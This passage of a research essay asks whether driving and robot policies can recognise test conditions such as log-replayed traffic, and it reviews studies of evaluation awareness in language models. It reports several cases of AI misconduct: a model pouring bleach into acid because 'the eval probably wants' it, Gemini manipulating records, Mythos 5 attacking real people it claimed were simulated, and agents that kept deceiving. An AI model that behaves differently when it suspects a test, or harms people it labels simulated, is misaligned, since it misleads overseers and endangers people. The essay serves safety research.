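Varying the physics during training made the biggest difference, since the policy trained with fixed physics never succeeded on the real arm. The benefit of memory is less certain. The policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 real attempts and the one without memory in 8 of 12, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally good.

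Peng and colleagues did not examine what the memory contained. The better results are consistent with it holding an estimate of the physics, but memory can also help in other ways, for instance by averaging out the sensor noise they added in training.

### Probing before the task

A controller can also gather information on purpose. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained one policy to take ten exploratory steps and another to do the task. A small network compresses the exploratory steps into a few numbers, which the task policy receives as extra input. The exploratory policy's reward depends only on how much those numbers help a separate model predict what will happen next in that environment.

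The tests used two simulated robots. One was a one-legged hopper with eight varying physical quantities, and the other was an arm with two varying quantities that strikes an object towards a target. In test environments with unfamiliar values, the hopper earned a reward of 1,303, 14% more than the best alternative. The arm left the object 16 cm from the target on average, against 26 cm for the best alternative. A policy that received the true physical values did only somewhat better, with a reward of 1,474 for the hopper and an average distance of 13 cm for the arm.

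In this study, a policy with memory did worse than a memoryless one on both robots, the opposite of the result with the puck. Evidently, training does not always produce a policy that infers the physics from experience, even when that is possible.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the compressing network labels showing which trials came from the same environment, and penalised it for giving different environments similar numbers. Without that penalty, the arm's average error nearly doubled to 31 cm, slightly worse than the memoryless policy's 30 cm. The main results also assume that the robot can return to its starting position after probing, which a car on a road can't do. When the robots had to continue from wherever probing left them, the method still beat every alternative on the hopper but only matched the memoryless policy on the arm.

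Later methods infer physics from ordinary interaction. In *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022), a robot slid unfamiliar objects across a table. A network predicted where each slide would end from a handful of earlier slides of the same object, without being given the object's mass or friction. The robot got within 5 cm of the target in 57.1% of attempts, compared with 42.6% for a model that did not receive the earlier slides.

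Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, make the inferred quantity explicit. Their controller predicts its next state as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $a_t$ the action. The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance over many environments. The coefficients $b_i$ describe the current environment, and the controller recalculates them from recent experience while it runs. Both the policy and a filter that blocks unsafe actions receive these coefficients.

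In a driving version, the state could include the speed of the car behind. One of the functions might then represent how much that car slows down when the tested car does, and its coefficient would fall to about zero in log replay. The controller would measure the missing reaction without having a category called "test". However, the functions are learned in training, so if the car behind never reacted in any training environment, no function would represent a reaction and the controller would have no coefficient to adjust.

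### What recurrent policies store

Better performance is only indirect evidence of what a policy's memory contains. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of recurrent policies, which are policies with memory, as they solved mazes and simple video games. In the maze task, the policy sees only the nine squares around it and has to find a goal on a grid of 100 squares. It makes several attempts at the same maze, keeping its memory between attempts while its position resets.

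Once the policy has found a good route, its memory settles into a loop that repeats with every attempt. If the researchers disturb the memory, it soon returns to the loop. Similar routes have similar loops, which suggests that the memory stores information about the route.

To check whether the policy uses this information, Li and colleagues transplanted part of the memory, copying in the components most closely related to the route and randomising everything else. The policy then skipped its exploration and typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only those components and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the memory changed the behaviour. But the stored information concerned routes through a maze, and they did not try to read physical quantities such as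 friction from the memory.

### Telling simulation from reality inside the network

Two recent robotics studies come closer to the question of whether a policy could recognise a test. Both looked inside policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data for signs that the policies distinguished the two.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position using camera images. The policy imitated real demonstrations, in which a person steered the arm, and simulated ones, in which a planning program steered it. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the policy succeeded in 10 of 20 real attempts. With simulated demonstrations added, the best policy succeeded in 19.

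The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether its input is simulated or real. In all four policies they examined, a probe was right 100% of the time just after the network had processed the images, which is unsurprising because simulated images look different from real ones. Just before the network output an action, the probes were still right 74% to 93% of the time. Nothing in the training rewarded the policies for identifying their surroundings, so they probably kept this information because it helped to predict the demonstrator's next move.

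Further experiments support this explanation. They used a second simulator in place of the real world to control the differences between the two environments exactly. Making the simulators look identical lowered the success rate when their physics differed, and giving the policy an explicit label for each simulator restored it. Making them look identical improved performance when their physics was the same. Being able to tell the simulators apart therefore helped only when they required different actions.

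Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, extended this to three harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. Their probes told simulated from real inputs with about 100% accuracy in every setting, even where plots of the network's activity showed the two overlapping. In two of the tasks, policies did worse when the environments differed only in physics than when they also looked different. The researchers attribute this to the policy having trouble telling the environments apart. But if the probes succeeded in every setting, the information was still in the network. The policy apparently failed to use it well, so a successful probe is weak evidence about a policy's behaviour.

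Separating simulation and reality more sharply can also hurt performance. When Lei and colleagues trained the network to do this, average success fell from 52% to 47%, probably because the policy could transfer less of what it had learned in simulation. Their best method gives the policy an explicit label, "simulated" or "real", and trains the rest of its internal activity to be the same for both. It succeeded in 147 of 270 attempts on a real robot, compared with 104 for ordinary mixed training. Engineers can therefore have good reason to tell a policy whether it is in a simulator.

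These two studies are only partial evidence that a driving policy could recognise a test. The policies distinguished simulation from reality, and in the pushing study they also behaved differently in each. But they could do so from a single image, without observing how anything responded to their actions. The equivalent clue in a driving test is the look of rendered camera images, not the failure of other traffic to react.

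### AdaptiveDriver

The closest driving example is AdaptiveDriver, a planner that Vasudevan and colleagues built because drivers differ from city to city. In nuPlan's recordings, for example, Boston drivers follow each other more closely than Pittsburgh drivers.

AdaptiveDriver contains a network called BehaviorNet that uses a map and the surrounding vehicles' last two seconds of movement to choose one of 16 sets of IDM parameters. The planner then works like PDM-Closed, except that it predicts those vehicles' movements using IDM with the chosen parameters instead of assuming constant velocity.

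To train BehaviorNet, the researchers took each recording and searched for the IDM parameters that best reproduced its traffic. They grouped the results into 16 clusters and trained the network to predict the right cluster. They also built a simpler version with one set of parameters for each of the four cities. The scores are:

| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Test14-hard, replay | Test14-hard, IDM |
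|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.5 | 91.8 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| AdaptiveDriver, four city sets | 93.0 | 93.3 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| AdaptiveDriver, 16 sets | 93.2 | 93.5 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

On Test14-hard, AdaptiveDriver scored 3.7 points higher than PDM-Closed in IDM traffic and 8.2 points higher in replay. Some of this difference probably comes from how the scenes were chosen, because Test14-hard is made up of PDM-Closed's worst scenes. On Val14, AdaptiveDriver's lead was 1.7 points in IDM traffic and 0.6 in replay.

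The scores also don't measure how much the planner benefits from identifying the traffic. In a smaller set of 560 scenes with IDM traffic, the planner scored 95.5 when Vasudevan and colleagues gave it the best-fitting parameters for each recording, 95.2 when they gave it only the right city's parameters, and 95.4 when BehaviorNet chose among the 16 sets. They take the small gap between 95.4 and 95.5 as a sign that BehaviorNet estimates the parameters accurately. But if perfect knowledge of each scene adds only 0.3 points to knowledge of the city, inaccurate estimates would also lower the score only slightly. Much of the gain over PDM-Closed may come from predicting that other cars will react.

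AdaptiveDriver nevertheless infers the kind of quantity that differs between simulators' traffic, such as how hard cars accelerate. nuPlan's IDM cars accelerate only half as hard as Boston drivers. Two seconds into a reactive test in Boston, BehaviorNet's input consists entirely of simulated movement. If its estimates are accurate, its output should by then have switched from a Boston style to something closer to nuPlan's default, whereas in replay it should stay with the Boston style. Comparing its outputs in the two modes would be a simple test of whether it distinguishes IDM cars from human drivers, but the paper reports only the planner's scores.

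Recognising log replay is a different task. People drove the replayed cars, so a network that infers driving style would detect nothing unusual. The replayed cars do not respond to the tested car, but BehaviorNet never learned about such responses because the recording vehicle always followed its recorded path when the researchers fitted the parameters. None of the 16 parameter sets represents cars that ignore the tested car, so in replay the network can only select the driving style that fits best.

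### What a policy needs to learn the difference

The robotics experiments make it plausible that a driving policy could learn to detect missing reactions, but all these controllers were trained in varied environments, and their training encouraged them to tell those environments apart. The probing policy received a direct reward for information, BehaviorNet was trained to predict labels, and the policies that imitated mixed demonstrations made better predictions if they could identify the kind of demonstration.

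A policy that has trained only in replay has no such incentive. Let $P(T \mid o)$ be the probability that the traffic is of kind $T$, given everything the policy has observed, $o$. For a given way of driving afterwards, the value of an action $a$ is the average

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_T P(T \mid o)\, Q_T(o,a),$$

where $Q_T$ is its value in traffic of kind $T$. If all training traffic is replayed, the probability of replay is 1 whatever the policy observes. Estimating it cannot improve any decision, so training has no reason to produce a network that does. Canevaro and colleagues trained DriveMLP this way.

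When Peng and colleagues fixed the puck's friction during training and varied everything else, the success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 48% on the real arm. The policy may not have learned to infer friction, or it may have adapted to the wrong value. A policy trained in log replay could likewise come to depend on other cars not reacting, without being able to tell whether they react.

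Training in a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic rewards a policy for telling the two apart. In the earlier example, pulling out scores an average of 0.078 points among timid cars and −0.34 among replayed ones. With equal numbers of both, a policy that can't tell them apart does best by always waiting, which scores zero. A policy that can tell them apart pulls out only among timid cars and averages 0.039 points per encounter. It doesn't need to be certain, because pulling out has a positive expected score once the probability that the cars are timid exceeds 81%.

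That incentive is real but weak, and training may never produce a policy that acts on it. CaRL was trained with both reactive and non-reactive traffic, but it had no history of the other cars' movements from which to tell the two apart. A policy with the same training mix and a memory would be much more likely to learn to do so.

Such a policy would have learned only to distinguish reactive from replayed traffic in simulation. But real drivers mostly react, so on a road it would probably behave as it does in reactive traffic. Its replay score would then measure driving that it rarely does outside replay. In practice, this would amount to recognising the test, even if nothing in the network represented the idea of a test.

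When training data mixes simulated scenes with recordings of real drives, the camera images also differ, since some are rendered and others are real. In the training data of Tian and colleagues, the simulated scenes put the car in unusual trouble, such as drifting off-centre or coming close to a collision, so rendered images tended to go with recovery manoeuvres. A network trained on such data might keep track of whether an image is rendered, as the robot policies did, but it wouldn't have to, because the car's position already shows that it needs to recover.

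Adding road data to training teaches a policy that replayed traffic does not react, but only if the car leaves its recorded path during the replay. Until it does, replay is the closest match to real driving, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a driving policy distinguishes replayed traffic from traffic that reacts. The robotics studies suggest a way to test this. Researchers could take two policies with memory, train one only in replayed traffic and the other in a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic, and run both through the same scenes with each kind of traffic. They could then train a probe to identify the kind of traffic from each policy's internal activity.

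The probe could pick up some other clue, such as the IDM cars' exact lane-keeping, so it would help to compare its accuracy with the highest that missing reactions alone would allow. If the reactive traffic behaved like attentive real drivers and the expected reaction were 0.1 m/s², a probe with three independent observations could be right at most 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that did much better would have to be using something other than the missing reactions. With an expected reaction of 0.8 m/s², the limit rises to about 92%. If missing reactions were the clue, accuracy should therefore start near 50% and rise as the tested car moves away from its recorded path.

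A transplant like the one in the maze study could then show whether the policy uses the information about traffic. Researchers would copy the relevant part of the policy's memory from a replayed scene into a reactive one and see whether the policy began to drive as it does in replay. If its driving stayed the same, the policy would not be acting on that information, even if its memory contained it.

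## Test recognition observed in language models and robot controllers

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Many write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can often read where this happens. Some of these models now control simulated robots, which makes them a little closer to a driving policy. But the evidence comes from general-purpose models, which responded to cues such as exam-style questions, odd clocks and invented colleagues. It doesn't show that replayed traffic triggers recognition.

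### A robot arm with a hazard in front of it

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as robot controllers. Each of the eleven tasks combines a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two bottles on the bench hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. In another, the operator wants a knife cleared away, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, the operator, following a script, insists up to three times.

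Every task comes in six settings that contain the same information. In the simplest, the model answers a chat question about what an imagined robot should do. In the most realistic, it controls a simulated arm in a closed loop, issuing one command at a time and seeing new camera images as it goes. Across all six models, the hazardous action occurred in 14% of episodes in the chat setting and 47% in the simulator.

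Alt also had another model read the reasoning and mark any suspicion of a test. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, that model marked suspicion in 19% of those that called for a single answer and 6% of those run in closed loop. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the lower closed-loop figure, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model whose reasoning was most often marked, wrote more in the simulator than in any single-answer setting.

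The main cue seems to have been the sequence of events in the scenario. In early versions of the benchmark, models that met a hazard straight away often flagged a possible test, so Alt put one or two innocuous tasks before each hazardous one. The models' output rarely mentioned that the surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images were not photorealistic.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounts for about two thirds of the suspicious episodes. It took the hazardous action in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Alt warns that if this pattern holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act dangerously in real use, but adds that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. Splitting DeepSeek's episodes by setting supports that caution:

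| Setting | Suspected a test | Took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat, with the model as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Camera image, single answer | 33% | 21% |
| Complete plan written in advance | 57% | 49% |
| Closed loop, text only | 9% | 48% |
| Closed loop, simulator | 29% | 80% |

Suspicion was common in chat, where DeepSeek rarely did anything unsafe. Even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, its uneven spread across settings would have produced unsafe behaviour rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without it, which is nearly two thirds of the actual gap. The same calculation explains a similar share of the gap for another model, Kimi K3 (25% against 38%), and all of the smaller gap for Qwen3.8-27B (57% against 63%). The remainder could be a real effect of suspicion or come from differences between the eleven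 tasks.

In one episode with the bleach and the acid, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and made the unsafe pour.

Every SayDo episode is a test, so every suspicion was correct, but this is weak evidence of how well the models can tell tests from real work. DeepSeek also suspected a test in 31% of the control episodes, which contained no hazard, and it might well suspect one in a real laboratory too. To measure recognition, researchers need to know how often the models suspect a test in real use.

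### Tests compared with real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a model write a new reply. This "simulated deployment" is a kind of log replay, since everything except the tested model's reply is recorded. As in the original NAVSIM, the test ends before anyone can respond to what the system did.

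The study used three measures of recognition, all for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was real use or a test. A monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor searched for any reasoning about the oversight process.

| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests |
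|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.8–76% |

On all three measures, simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The ordinary tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real use came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

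The separate copy identified almost every ordinary test, but a model that acted on its labels would often be wrong. A test is about 18 times as likely as real use to be labelled a test. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a conversation labelled a test has only about a 2% chance of being one.

Simulated deployment is harder when the model uses tools. A model doing programming work issues commands and reads the results, but the recording contains only the results of the earlier model's commands. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate the missing results. A judge, also a language model, then had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing one real and one simulated. At first it picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of pairs.

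That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the simulator more information, including the original recording, a matching copy of the code and examples of past results. So a simulator's responses can reveal that it is a simulator, and better responses can remove that clue, at least for this judge. Williams and colleagues note that the original recording helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. Log replay is limited in the same way when a driving policy departs from the recorded drive.

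### Doubts about other people

In some studies, the cue that suggested a test was how others behaved or whether they were real. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which AI agents write chat messages on behalf of employees to divide up a project's tasks. Two employees have privately refused to work with a certain colleague, so their agents come under pressure to explain a preference they are supposed to keep secret.

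Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of 350 agents in 70 runs, using seven models whose reasoning is fully visible. Ninety agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed, and 58 of the 90 treated the people, the world or the data as made up. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because its clock moved forward each time they used a tool.

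The doubts often began with an odd detail, which the agent blamed on whoever had written the scenario. In one run, for example, the agent acting for the manager suspected that the environment had filled in the manager's reply beforehand. This is fairly close to recognising log replay, but the agent was guessing about a single message, and its guess was not based on a colleague's failure to react. The colleagues in this office did react, because other AI agents were answering for them.

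Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 cases. They suspected a constructed situation in 68% and 74% of their placements in the office, compared with 2% to 18% for the other five models. DeepSeek also accounted for most of the suspicion in SayDo. Recognition evidently varies widely between models in the same setting, so a result for one driving policy would be weak evidence about another.

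The suspicious agents were no more honest, either. Taraz and colleagues report that awareness of the test did not suppress deception.

Simulated worlds also give themselves away through faults in their bookkeeping. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, lists the faults that revealed a simulated lunar habitat to the AI agents operating it:

- Equipment readings were zero at the start, because the plant had not yet run.
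- Timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a date.
- The clock froze, so two successive readings carried the same time.
- The crew had placeholder names.
- Sensor names and reporting conventions matched those of a publicly available simulator.
- Crew members briefly vanished from their compartments.

A replay test can have similar faults. A log contains only the road users that the recording vehicle detected, so a replayed car may vanish when the recording vehicle lost sight of it, even if the tested car is right beside it. nuPlan scenes also start in the middle of a drive, often at speed, whereas a real drive starts from a standstill. A policy that remembers the whole drive could use this difference to recognise the test, unlike one that receives only the last two seconds.

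Engineers can correct faults like these one at a time, as Habdank did, without changing the rest of the simulation. But to make the traffic react to the car, they would have to replace the log replay.

The best evidence that a model can recognise a simulation from responses to its own actions comes from cybersecurity exercises. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 such exercises at the UK AI Security Institute. The models issued computer commands, and a simulator made up the results. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models did so in less than 10% each. In one run, Claude Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was genuine, because a fake one would reveal the simulation. A similar check in driving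 would be to brake and see whether the driver behind brakes too.

These percentages don't show which details made the simulation recognisable. An implausible file or date in the results might have been enough, and such a clue would be more like the habitat's placeholder names than like a driver who fails to brake.

### Recognition can make behaviour worse

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the company's Gemini model does not always behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers often assume that models do, and that tests therefore make them look safer than they are. The team put Gemini in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, and the model can either report the gaps or invent the missing data. In another, it has to guess a number from unreliable hints, but can also open the file that contains the answer.

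A second model read Gemini's full reasoning. In runs where Gemini clearly reasoned that the scenario was contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better than average when its reasoning treated the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and worse when its reasoning treated it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run it called the scenario a classic ethics test but still manipulated the data, calling this "an incredibly clever puzzle".

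The team stresses that this is an association and does not prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour. Even so, it undermines the idea that a model will behave at least as badly in real use as in a test it recognises. A driving policy that recognised a simulation could likewise become more or less careful, depending on what its training had rewarded there.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with access to the real internet, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test, and wrote that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the situation in a safe simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person. The model increasingly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but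 when left to continue its task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

One of the model's arguments was that the target must be an AI agent because its software project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The file is about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the view that the target was simulated, which allowed the model to continue its task. They call this motivated reasoning.

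A driving policy that treated missing reactions as a sign of simulation could mistake a real encounter with an inattentive driver for a test, which would be much more dangerous than failing to recognise a test.

### Measuring recognition in a policy that writes nothing

Researchers have three kinds of evidence for recognition: what a system writes, what its internal activity contains, and how its behaviour changes.

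**Stated reasoning** is the easiest evidence to study, but it is incomplete. In the simulated cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it said the exercise was an alignment test in 45%. Either it had suspected a test without saying so or the question prompted the suspicion, and its written reasoning doesn't show which. In SayDo, Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in 603 episodes, but Alt could read only summaries of its reasoning.

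Searching the text can also produce false positives. In the office study, a first search found 3,768 sentences that might express awareness of a test. On closer inspection, the agent was not treating its world as constructed in 62% of them. In many of these, it was only describing that world correctly, for example by noting which employee it was acting for.

Most planners tested in nuPlan produce only a path, so researchers cannot read their reasoning or ask them questions. Some newer driving models also write explanations or reasoning, including OpenEMMA, LLaViDA and Alpamayo-R1, which are covered by the evaluation framework *SSP* (2026). Researchers could search the text these models write for mentions of a simulation, as they do with language models. There is no well-known case of a driving model writing that it was in a simulation, but that may only mean that few people have checked.

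General-purpose models can now also drive a real car, though barely. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them steer a Toyota Corolla around cones in a parking lot and gave them a text field to explain each command. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive until the researchers reworded the task and changed what the tools reported. It was later the only model to finish the course.

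Ramabadran and colleagues suggest that awareness of being evaluated might partly explain why the wording mattered, but this is speculation. A model might refuse to drive a real car simply out of caution. The course also had no other traffic, so the experiment can't show how a model interprets drivers who don't react.

Researchers can probe any network whose internal activity they can access, including one that produces no text. As the work on robot policies showed, a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so researchers also have to change the internal activity and see whether the network behaves differently. Google DeepMind cites such an experiment on Claude Opus, in which the model misbehaved more often when researchers altered its internal activity so that it mentioned evaluations less. This is better evidence than a correlation that recognising a test affects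 behaviour, although the alteration may have had other effects.

**Changed behaviour** can also be evidence of test recognition for any policy, but a driving policy may behave differently only because it depends on the kind of traffic it was trained with, or because it is reacting sensibly to a tailgater. With a language model, researchers can change a cue, such as the format of a question, and leave the task the same. In a driving test, the cue is that other vehicles don't react to the policy's car. This is also part of the traffic the policy has to deal with, so changing it also changes the task.

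One solution would be to measure the policy's response some time after the missing reaction. Early in a simulated drive, the tested car brakes, and a car some way behind it slows down in one version but not in the other. That car then turns off. Once it has left the policy's direct input, and with the tested car at the same position and speed in both versions, a pedestrian steps towards the road. A policy without memory has to respond identically in both versions. If a policy with memory responds differently, the earlier missing reaction must have affected how it drives.

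Even that would not prove that the policy had recognised a test, because a sensible driver might also take more care after meeting someone who wasn't paying attention. But if the policy took less care around the pedestrian after the car behind had failed to react, caution could not explain it, and there would be a serious possibility that the policy had recognised a simulation.
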